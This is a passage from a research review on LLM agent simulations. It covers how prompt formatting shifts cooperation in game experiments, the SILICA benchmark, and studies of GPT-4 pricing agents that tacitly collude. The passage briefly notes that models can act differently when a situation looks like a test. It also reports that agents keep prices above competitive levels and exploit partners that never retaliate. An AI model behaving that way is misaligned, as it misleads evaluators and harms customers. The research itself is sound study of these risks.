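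Their point about stakes applies to agents only indirectly. A language model has no rent to pay, and a loss affects its behaviour only through what the scaffold shows it or stops it from doing. A simulated seller that goes bankrupt may get a one-line message, whereas a real seller's agent may face refund requests, an angry owner and a frozen account. The simulation has to reproduce this feedback. The point about scrutiny carries over more directly, since models sometimes act differently when a situation looks like a test. Unlike experimental economists, who cannot control the experiences that people bring into the laboratory, researchers simulating agents can write an agent's whole memory. They cannot, however, remove what the model learned in training.

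Short simulations may miss failures that take time to develop. The party in Smallville took two simulated days and Project Deal took a week, but the group AI Digest has run agents with a shared chat and real internet access for more than a year. Li and Tao warn that an agent whose character comes from a prompt may behave consistently at first and drift later.

Finally, people intervene in real systems. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and Lee and colleagues observe that readers cannot tell from its public posts how far the agents acted on their own or were told by users what to write. Most simulations leave out such users. This could lead a simulation to overstate the danger, because a real user might stop an agent that misbehaves, or to understate it, because a user might encourage the agent.

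### How much depends on the environment

Several of these conditions concern the environment and not the agents. What people do depends partly on what their surroundings allow, reward and make visible. The same population can end up in very different states under different voting rules, pricing systems, moderation policies or recommendation algorithms, even if nobody's preferences change. Li and Tao argue that researchers have neglected the environment, and that many teams assume a network of agents will behave like a real society if each agent is realistic enough.

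A simulation cannot properly test a policy that works through a mechanism the simulation lacks. Suppose a platform wants to slow the spread of false stories by showing them to fewer users. If the simulation has no feed, researchers can only mention the policy in the agents' prompts, which tests how agents respond to hearing about it. Starting conditions cause a similar problem. Researchers who simulate a new regulation often describe it in the prompts, so the agents know about it immediately. In reality, some people hear about it late or never, and the short-run effect may depend on how fast the news spreads.

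Some researchers reply that the field mainly needs better agents. Others worry that detailed environments would bring back the rigid assumptions of older agent-based models, so that the rules would determine the result and the language models would add only surface detail. Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but answer that a vague environment still contains assumptions, hidden in prompts and turn order where nobody can check them. They want researchers to write the mechanisms down, change one at a time and report how much the outcome changes.

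Li and Tao write only about agents that stand in for people, but their argument seems at least as strong for AI agents. A deployed shopping agent sees only the products a website returns and can take only the actions its tools permit. Li and Tao do not measure how much the environment and the agents each contribute to an outcome, and the balance surely varies. The gossip experiment offers some support for the argument, because the agents' behaviour changed although their rules did not.

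When a simulation is used to study AI agents in an online marketplace, the environment it has to reproduce is software, which is easier to copy than a human society. The marketplace's operator could therefore build a simulation with the real rules and search engine. Outside researchers usually cannot, because they do not know how the platform ranks its products.

### Results that go out of date

Even a simulation that matched its target perfectly would match it only for a while. Munger uses "temporal validity" to mean external validity when the target is in the future, as it is whenever someone uses research to make a decision. Governments could once use censorship to keep news coverage favourable, but this stopped working when enough people had camera phones and internet access. No amount of data from before smartphones existed could have shown how they would change the effect of censorship.

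Munger distinguishes between an effect changing for the same people and the population itself changing. When both happen, researchers need frequent new studies with up-to-date samples. Political scientists could often ignore these changes because politics changed slowly compared with the time it takes to publish research, but Munger argues that online behaviour changes too quickly for that.

AI agents change especially quickly because companies replace their models every few months. Gringras's paper, dated October 2026, tested model versions from February. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from one version may not transfer to another model. The population of agents also changes as owners switch models and new kinds of agent appear. Repeating an old simulation with the newest model addresses only part of the problem if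 the real market now contains different competitors.

Simulations have an advantage here because repeating one with a new model is much quicker than repeating a study of people. Researchers also need current information about which agents are in use and what they do, so that they know what to simulate. Munger similarly urges social scientists to do more purely descriptive work. Theory can also help researchers judge which results will outlast a model. If agents raise prices because their owners reward profit and the market has few sellers, the result may well persist, but the next release may remove it if the cause is one model misreading one phrase in its instructions.

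### Success and failure at imitating people

Some of the evidence for using simulations to study people is impressive. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about this use. They identify five problems, all of which they consider tractable: too little diversity, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, excessive eagerness to please, human-looking results from non-human mechanisms, and poor accuracy in unfamiliar situations. Researchers could build agents from interviews, as in the project with 1,000 people, and train models on data from past experiments.

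The largest test they cite covered 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. On a measure of how closely predicted effects tracked the real ones, adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91% and ordinary people who made the same predictions scored 84%. GPT-3.5 scored 82%, and two versions of GPT-3 scored 25% and −9%, so a conclusion based on GPT-3 would soon have been badly out of date. The reported results do not include GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

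Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. They hope simulations will eventually replace some studies of people. Jessica, in a 2025 post on a statistics blog, is more doubtful that they can replace such studies, because researchers would still have to collect human results to check the simulation.

Hut and Masoero (2026) carried out such a check at Amazon in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* They took 67 past marketing experiments in which a large online shop had shown customers different versions of an advertisement and counted clicks. For each experiment, they created 1,000 agents, each with the profile of a real customer who had taken part, and showed every agent both versions. For example, an agent with the profile of a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics might have to decide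 whether to click on a banner about free shipping or one about a 20% discount.

The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but they greatly exaggerated its size. Their average error was several times the typical real effect. Hut and Masoero also checked whether the simulation would have led to the same decision about launching the new version. The verdict could be positive, negative or unclear. The simulation agreed with the real experiment 41% of the time, which is hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing, given a standard error of six points.

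They then calibrated the agents on 16 of the experiments. They simulated customers' behaviour from before each experiment, compared it with what those customers had done, and used the difference to correct the later predictions. This reduced the squared error, excluding measurement noise, by a factor of about 77. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the real effects were small, so any correction that shrinks exaggerated predictions will greatly reduce the error, even if it does not help the company pick the better advertisement.

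These agents never interacted, so the test concerns simulated customers and not a simulated society. We also learn almost nothing from it about AI agents themselves. Even if the agents had predicted every click correctly, that would show that a model can imitate shoppers, but not how it shops when someone gives it a budget. An agent that plays a 35-year-old customer has different instructions from an agent that buys things for one, even if both run on the same model. Calibration makes the two differ more, because it corrects the model's own tendencies until the output looks human.

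The exaggerated response to a change of banner also does not count against using simulations to study AI. Hut and Masoero regard it as a mismatch between how models and people make decisions. If shopping agents in real use overreact in the same way, sellers could exploit this, and a researcher studying AI would want the simulation to preserve it. Finding out whether they do would require testing agents with a shopping agent's instructions and tools, then comparing the results with records of what such agents buy.

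## Do the results survive a change of wording, setup or model?

Few researchers have the time and data to compare simulated agents with agents in real use. An easier first check is to change a detail of the simulation and see whether the finding persists. A representation-level change presents the same information to an agent differently, for example by turning a paragraph of instructions into a list. A design-level change alters the information itself, or the simulation's rules, population or setting. If a finding disappears after a representation-level change, it probably depended on an incidental detail of presentation.

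Few teams check whether their results survive a change of wording, setup or model. Li and Tao observe that much of the literature offers only a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism. The literature is growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year. Two projects from 2026 tested robustness systematically, one on four commercial models and the other on twelve small ones.

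### One persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two agents play ten rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

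Both agents received the same persona, a short description of the character to play. One version, written in prose, told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, study its opponent for exploitable patterns, and adjust its strategy to gain an advantage while staying competitive. A second version put these points in a bulleted list, and a third put them in a table with labels such as "Goal" and "Style". The team ran each version 30 times with each model.

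With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agents cooperated in 98% of rounds when their persona was written in prose and in 23% when it was written in bullet points. The paper gives the drop as 76 percentage points. The same team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives it as 75.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A researcher who used only one format would have reported either that these agents almost always cooperate or that they usually betray each other, depending on the format.

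The same change lowered cooperation by about 77 points in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The follow-up compares every pair of formats:

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

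*Change in cooperation rate, in percentage points, when two agents with the same persona play each other.*

The three versions may not mean the same thing. The prose mentions competitiveness only in passing, whereas the bullets and the table make it a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", which an agent could take as a stronger hint to defect. This might explain Gemini's results, since Gemini behaved almost identically with the bullets and the table, but it can't explain GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated about as often with the table as with the prose, even though the table uses nearly the same words as the bullets. A change of layout and a few added labels therefore moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 74 points.

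Switching from prose to bullets appeared to have little effect on DeepSeek's cooperation, but the table lowered it by almost 8 points. Stable results under one alternative format are therefore weak evidence that a model's results will be stable under others.

Ye and colleagues tried two other kinds of change with the prose persona. When they described the two options as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more often than with the standard description. Different descriptions of the game changed the other models' cooperation by less than 10 points. The team also varied whether agents saw the history of earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, and with or without summary statistics. This changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models. The layout of the persona mattered much more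 than the layout of the history, which would have been hard to predict from the prompts alone.

### Interaction can enlarge a difference or hide it

The team also had single agents play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Against these programs, the switch from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. The effect was also larger between two agents for Claude (78 points, compared with 32 against the programs) and Gemini (36 compared with 7), but smaller for DeepSeek (1 compared with 10).

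Ye and colleagues call the spread of a small difference through a group a "butterfly effect". In this game, retaliation may plausibly cause it. If a format makes an agent slightly more likely to defect early, its partner may defect in return, and the pair may never return to cooperating. The program that always cooperates cannot retaliate.

Interaction can also hide a difference between personas. When GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona played the program that always cooperates, they earned 2 points per round more than agents with the prose persona. An agent facing this program gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so in practically every round the prose agents cooperated and the table agents defected. Yet two agents with the table persona cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. A researcher who watched only pairs of these agents would call them cooperative and miss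 that they exploit a partner that never retaliates. In a real market, that partner might be a cheaper agent or a simple program.

However, the comparison is flawed because the prompts also differed. Agents in the two-agent games were told that the other player was also a model with the same prompt framing, while agents in the other games were told that their opponent followed a fixed policy. Agents may cooperate more with a player they have been told resembles them, so some of the difference between the two kinds of game could come from the prompt wording rather than the interaction.

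### An echo chamber, and null results that did not last

The other case study simulates a social network. Each of 100 agents has a short biography and a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, the active agents see recent posts from the agents they are connected to, and they post, repost, reply or stay silent. The team measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion.

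In the first paper, which reports mainly on GPT-5.2, the share of reposts and replies that stayed within an opinion group depended on the structure of the network. The share was 46% when few of the initial connections joined like-minded agents and 54% when somewhat more did. It also depended on which agents held the best-connected positions, ranging from 69% when opponents of regulation held them to 76% when supporters did. A theory of echo chambers should predict that it matters who is connected to whom, so these results do not show that the simulation is fragile.

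In that paper, raising the chance that an agent is active in a given round from 30% to 50% had no significant effect, and neither did lengthening agents' memory from two rounds to four. Increasing the number of posts in each agent's feed from five to ten strengthened the echo chamber slightly, from 54% to 57%.

The follow-up reached different conclusions about the same settings. For GPT-5.2, the activity rate now had a significant effect and feed size no longer did. Activity mattered in all four model families, memory length mattered in three, and feed size mattered little. The follow-up used a statistical test that compares runs with matching random seeds, which can detect smaller effects and might explain why activity became significant. The test does not explain the feed result, because the estimated effect of feed size on one of the two measures fell from 0.030 to 0.001. Ye and colleagues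 had warned that finding no significant effect from a change does not prove robustness, and their later results support that warning.

Persona format mattered here too. GPT-5.2 agents with bulleted and prose personas chose the same type of action (post, reply or stay silent) 99.7% of the time, so comparing only action types would have shown almost no difference. But they often chose different agents to respond to. Agents with prose personas interacted more across opinion groups, which weakened the echo chamber.

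### SILICA

The largest test so far covers more games and models, but none of the leading commercial models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes SILICA, a benchmark of five games with published human results for comparison. Three are a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a set of bargaining games. In the fourth, players request a number of points and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. In the fifth, a group has to settle on a shared name. Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs with twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were all small enough for one consumer graphics card.

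In the public goods game, four agents receive 20 points each per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every agent, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and about 15% after ten rounds.

Bin Tareaf counted a language model as matching people if its average contribution was reliably within 10 percentage points of the human average, a margin set in advance. Eight of the 11 models matched in the first round, but none did in the last. Over the ten rounds, contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in only one. Contributions from a simple rule-based agent that contributes if others do, of the kind used in older agent-based models, fell from 48% to 7%. They followed the human pattern much more closely than the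 language models' contributions did.

In human experiments, people contribute more when players can punish each other by spending points to take points away. Bin Tareaf could compare games with and without this option for nine models, but in four of them the option significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most points on punishment.

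Bin Tareaf changed one detail at a time and compared each model's behaviour in each game with its behaviour in the standard version. Design-level changes had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons, and representation-level changes in 8 of 71. The models were therefore sensitive mostly to content, as we would want from agents that read their instructions. For example, giving agents a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two models that had always cooperated.

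Some changes in how the prompt presented the same information still had very large effects. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, with every word and payoff unchanged, lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised another model's contributions to the common pool by 21 points.

The figure of 8 in 71 offers little reassurance. Each changed version had only about ten runs per model, so the test could miss moderate effects. The count also depends on how researchers classify changes. Ye and colleagues treat describing the actions in moral terms as a representation-level change because the payoffs stay the same, but Bin Tareaf treats it as design-level because words like "exploit" add a judgement. An instruction to reason step by step lowered one model's cooperation by 99 points. Many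 researchers would consider that instruction neutral, but it counts as design-level in SILICA.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later release of similar size from the same laboratory, cooperated in every round.

### Recalled or computed behaviour

The games in SILICA are famous, so models may repeat results from their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing if the responder rejects, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer. But people often reject offers below about a third of the points.

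In an altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. An agent that maximizes its points would reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it, while an agent that copies the human pattern would switch from rejecting to accepting at around 30. The two agents behave differently only when the offer is between 30 and 40, because both reject lower offers and accept higher ones. In the original experiment, the same model played both roles, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range.

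Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, and included 33 and 37. Only one of the twelve models switched in the right place. This was R1-Distill, the only one with special training in reasoning, which rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The other models failed in different ways:

- Two raised their threshold but not reliably to the right place, two lowered it, and three did not move it.
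- Three had no clear threshold. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting.
- Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it switched where people do and lost points by doing so.

An average rejection rate would mix all these cases together. Bin Tareaf interprets Qwen3-32B's threshold as memorised, but the evidence for this is mixed. The model showed no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised human pattern should appear most readily. It may instead have responded to the new payoff for rejection but miscalculated its size.

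The prisoner's dilemma offers clearer evidence of recall in the same model. People often defect in the last round because their opponent can no longer retaliate. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always better, Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds. This suggests that it was repeating the familiar pattern of last-round defection.

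### Which failures matter for which use

Several of these failures matter only when the agents stand in for people. The agents' contributions don't decline as human ones do, and their cooperation rates lie outside the human range, but neither matters in a study of AI agents. The same is true of the low variety discussed earlier, which Wu and colleagues found to be typical in the simulation studies that measured it.

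Good predictions may not be enough to justify using a simulation to draw conclusions about people. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* distinguishes predicting what people did in an experiment from replacing the experiment. To replace it, researchers also need reason to think that the simulation captures the process that produces human behaviour.

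The punishment result is a failure if the agents are meant to stand in for people, so a sociologist should not use them to design a system of fines. But it may be a discovery about AI agents themselves. Someone who runs a platform for such agents might want to know that penalties could make some of them less cooperative, and could test this with the models that the platform's users run.

Sensitivity to format, differences between models, and recall matter in both uses, but recall matters for a different reason in each. In human-target use, a recalled result only repeats an old experiment. In AI-target use, it is real behaviour of the model, but a deployed agent may behave differently in situations that don't resemble the textbook game. For example, an agent that defects in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma will not necessarily cheat a supplier at the end of a contract.

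### How many wordings should a study use?

Many researchers account for randomness by running the same prompt many times. This measures how much the results vary between runs, but not how much they depend on the prompt.

Suppose researchers want to know the average cooperation rate across all the reasonable ways to word an agent's instructions. Let the average rate differ between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.30, and let runs of the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. With W wordings chosen at random and R runs of each, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is

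SE = √( 0.30² / W + 0.10² / (W × R) ).

For thirty runs of a single wording, this gives √(0.09 + 0.0003), or about 0.30. For three runs of each of ten wordings, it gives √(0.009 + 0.0003), or about 0.10. Both designs use thirty runs, but the second is three times as precise. More runs of one wording hardly help, because the first term stays at 0.09 however large R becomes.

Researchers who use only one wording also cannot detect this problem from their data. They would calculate a standard error of 0.10/√30, or about 0.02, which is correct for their prompt but about sixteen times too small as a measure of uncertainty across wordings.

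The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample, but nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts to sample from. Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models*, suggest using the purpose of the simulation to decide what to vary. In their example of a simulated discussion forum, they vary the style of each user's description and the order in which the prompt lists the possible actions. They also recommend randomising the order in which agents act and repeating the simulation to detect results that depend on which agent goes first.

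An average across formats can also mislead. If agents cooperate 98% of the time with one format and 23% with another, the average of about 60% describes neither. Researchers should report the spread as well as the average, and they need to test several models, because the spread differs greatly between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek.

### Matching the claim to the test

Ye and colleagues turned their results into a procedure for auditing simulations, called TRAILS. It lists five kinds of representation-level change: the format of a description, the order of instructions, their wording, the presentation of past events, and the sequence of interactions. It also lists eight kinds of design-level change, including the choice of model, the agents' memory, network structure and population size.

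A researcher first states the claim and what would have to remain true for it to hold. The researcher then chooses which changes to test, sorts them by whether they ought to matter, and fixes the number of runs and the acceptable amount of variation before seeing any results. The audit ends in one of four verdicts. A claim is *robust* if it holds under every change tested, *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the conditions that ought to matter, *implementation-sensitive* if a change that should be irrelevant overturns it, and *inconclusive* if there is too little evidence to decide.

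By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive. The first paper classified the claim that the social network produces an echo chamber as scope-limited, because the result depended on the initial connections. The follow-up classified the same claim as inconclusive, because the team had not specified how strong the clustering must be to count as an echo chamber.

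Under this procedure, the researcher must decide which changes should affect the results. Ye and colleagues treat moral language as relevant to cooperation, so its 19-point effect only narrows the claim. If they had treated it as irrelevant, the same effect would have been evidence against the claim.

This decision also changes when the target is AI. The layout of a persona has no counterpart in human society, so an effect of layout is a fault in a simulation of people. But deployed agents do have written instructions, which some companies write as prose and others as lists. Layout is then a real condition of the target, and the finding applies only to agents whose instructions have a certain format. Ye and colleagues designed TRAILS for simulations of human behaviour and do not discuss this case.

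SILICA sorts findings into three grades instead of auditing them one by one. A finding is *exploratory* if it appears in the standard version of a game with at least one model. It is *robust* if its direction also holds in at least 80% of the versions tested and in at least three model families, and does not reverse when the payoffs change. It is *transferable* if it also matches the human data within the margin and the transcripts suggest that it arose the same way as it does among people.

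No finding in SILICA was graded transferable. Only one, that groups of agents settle on a shared name, was graded robust, and the rest were exploratory. This fits the advice of Anthis and colleagues to use simulations for exploratory work for now. The grades have weaknesses. Bin Tareaf did not include them in the plan deposited before the experiments, and a finding can count as robust even if its size varies greatly, because only its direction has to persist. The top grade also makes sense only for human-target use, because findings for AI-target use would have to be compared with records of deployed agents.

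Some teams already limit their claims to what their tests can support. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, regulators, investors and customers to study what happens when benchmark makers keep their questions private. In the simulation, keeping questions private narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test on real data. For their statistics, they rely on a version in which fixed rules replace the language models, because they could run far fewer simulations with language models.

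The field has no agreed standard for validation. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, argue that validation methods are sparse, inconsistent and rarely shared between disciplines. They fear that policymakers and epidemiologists will start to rely on unvalidated simulators. They propose that researchers temporarily stop expanding and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluation procedures. SILICA is a step in this direction, since its games, code, transcripts and results are public. However, future models may train on that material, so a shared benchmark would need new variants from time to time.

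### When fragility is the finding

Every empirical method is sensitive to choices like these. Surveys depend on how researchers phrase the questions, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have developed ways of dealing with this sensitivity. Social scientists, for instance, sometimes repeat an analysis with every defensible combination of choices and report how often the conclusion holds. Simulations with language models need similar routines, and they have unusually many details to vary, because any sentence in a prompt can change.

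Another objection is that thorough audits take too many resources. Ye and colleagues answer that a study needs few checks if it is meant only to suggest ideas and many if it is meant to guide policy, and that researchers can concentrate on the details most likely to affect their claim. The calculation above also shows that some checking requires no extra runs, because a team can spread the runs it already plans over several wordings.

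When a simulation is used to study AI agents, sensitivity to format matters more as a sign of risk in deployment than as an objection to the experiment. If bullet points changed the behaviour of every participant in a human experiment, we would suspect a flaw in the experiment. But deployed agents run on the same kinds of model and read the same kinds of text as simulated ones, so they are probably sensitive to format too. A company might tidy up its agents' instructions without changing any rule and find that agents which used to cooperate now undercut each other. It might not notice the cause, and a safety test from before the change would no longer apply.

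A result too fragile to support a claim such as "these agents cooperate" can therefore still be evidence of risk, because it may support the claim that their cooperation depends on details that nobody monitors. That claim also needs testing, since the evidence for the 75-point drop comes from one ten-round game with one competitive persona and no tools. Deployed agents usually have much longer instructions, in which the layout of a few lines may matter less. Researchers could test this by rewriting a deployed agent's full instructions in ten equivalent ways and running each version several times.

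## Would pricing agents that collude in simulation collude in real markets?

In several simulated markets, language model agents whose instructions mention only profit have set prices well above the competitive level. If deployed agents did the same, customers would pay more, and competition law might not help them, because a violation generally requires an agreement between the sellers. Whether this would happen in real markets depends largely on why the simulated prices are high. It could happen if each seller keeps its price up because it expects the others to punish a cut. But sellers that stick to a carelessly chosen opening price are giving up profit, which a real owner or rival would probably notice.

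### How sellers can collude without talking

Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. For example, suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit, and each sells

Q = 10 − 2p + p′

units per period, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If each seller picks the price that earns it the most this period, given the other's price, both charge 4, sell 6 units and earn 18. This is the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge 5.5, sell 4.5 units from each and earn 20.25 from each. Economists call this the monopoly price.

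Two independent sellers would both prefer 5.5 to 4, but each can gain by undercutting the other:

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |

Suppose A cuts its price to 4, and B responds by charging 4 in every later period. A gains 2.25 once and then loses 2.25 per period. Whether the cut pays depends on A's discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit next period. Undercutting does not pay if

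20.25 / (1 − δ) ≥ 22.5 + 18δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (22.5 − 20.25) / (22.5 − 18) = 0.5. Sellers that value next period's profit at least half as much as this period's can therefore hold the price at 5.5 without exchanging a word. B's threat is credible, because 4 is the best reply to a rival that charges 4. (If A could choose any price, it would undercut to 4.375 and earn 22.78, which raises the threshold to about 0.53.)

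The punishment works only if B notices the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar two-price model in which the rival detects a cut with probability ρ. With the numbers above, its formula gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + ρ). The threshold is 0.5 if B always notices and 0.67 if B notices half the time. If B never notices, it is 1, which no seller reaches.

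A company that deploys a pricing agent influences both conditions, since it writes the agent's goal and chooses its data. Patience is probably the easier one to meet, because an agent that changes its prices every day has little reason to value tomorrow's profit much less than today's.

### Pricing algorithms before language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can arrive at high prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning. Such a program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, p), of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s, where s is the pair of prices from the previous period. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

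new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation),

where α sets how fast the program learns. Two such programs, each learning only from its own profits, settled on prices well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. As *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains, many readers took this pattern as evidence of punishment, and it made the study a landmark for competition policy.

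These programs are hard to use in practice because they need very long training. When Keppo and colleagues trained some in the same way, they considered training complete only after a program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. A language model needs no such training, which removes one of the main reasons to doubt that companies would deploy agents of this kind.

### Two GPT-4 agents in one market

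Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. With two sellers, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The cost is 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

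The agents did not have this formula. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay, and up to 100 past periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received two notes it had written in the previous period, one with plans and one with insights. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and the prompt did not reveal that the competitor was a program.

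Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models in a market with no competitor. Only GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs, so they used it. This check matters because an agent that cannot find the best price without a competitor may also overprice against a rival, even if it isn't colluding.

"Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the agent's top priority. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 under the second prompt and were substantially higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, with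 total profits close to the maximum. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, agents with the first prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so they did not lack the information about lower prices that the second prompt gave.

High prices persisted when Fish and colleagues made demand random, gave one seller a better product, or gave each seller a different prompt. In the last case, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Prompt wording also mattered in auctions between two bidders who valued an item equally. Bidders kept 11.5% of the item's value on average if told that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% if told that higher bids win more often.

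In another variation, the team added to the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685. Theory doesn't predict much of a change, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit and is still patient enough to collude. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents fail to respond to impatience.

In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in models. Other models respond differently. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the second, only 29% did, and the average price was below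 the competitive price.

### Do the agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the team tested whether the plans affected prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and erased the agent's insights. They then compared its next price with the one it had originally set. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly markup over cost of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

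This is good evidence that written plans influence prices, but weaker evidence that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. The inserted sentences include instructions not to make large cuts, so an agent that simply follows its notes would charge more whether or not it expected retaliation. Only about 0.3% of the original sentences mention price wars. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the first prompt may avoid price wars without mentioning them, since the inserted sentences raised those agents' prices by only 0.020, compared with 0.058 for agents with the second prompt.

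The team also measured how each agent's price followed its rival's. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next. With the second prompt, it was only 0.002 lower. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

### Telling collusion from anchoring and poor optimisation

A seller may lower its price after a rival's cut because doing so earns it more in the current period, not because it is punishing the rival. In the worked example, the most profitable price for the current period is (12 + p′) / 4, so a seller that ignores the future would still lower its price by 0.25 for every 1 that its rival cuts. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) calculates the same benchmark for markets with two language model sellers and gets 0.29 to 0.43, depending on the market. A punishing response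 would have to be larger than this benchmark, but Fish and colleagues found a response of only 0.10. Their figure is not strictly comparable with the benchmark, because it averages over ordinary price movements and looks one period ahead, but such a weak response gives little support to the idea that punishment keeps the price up.

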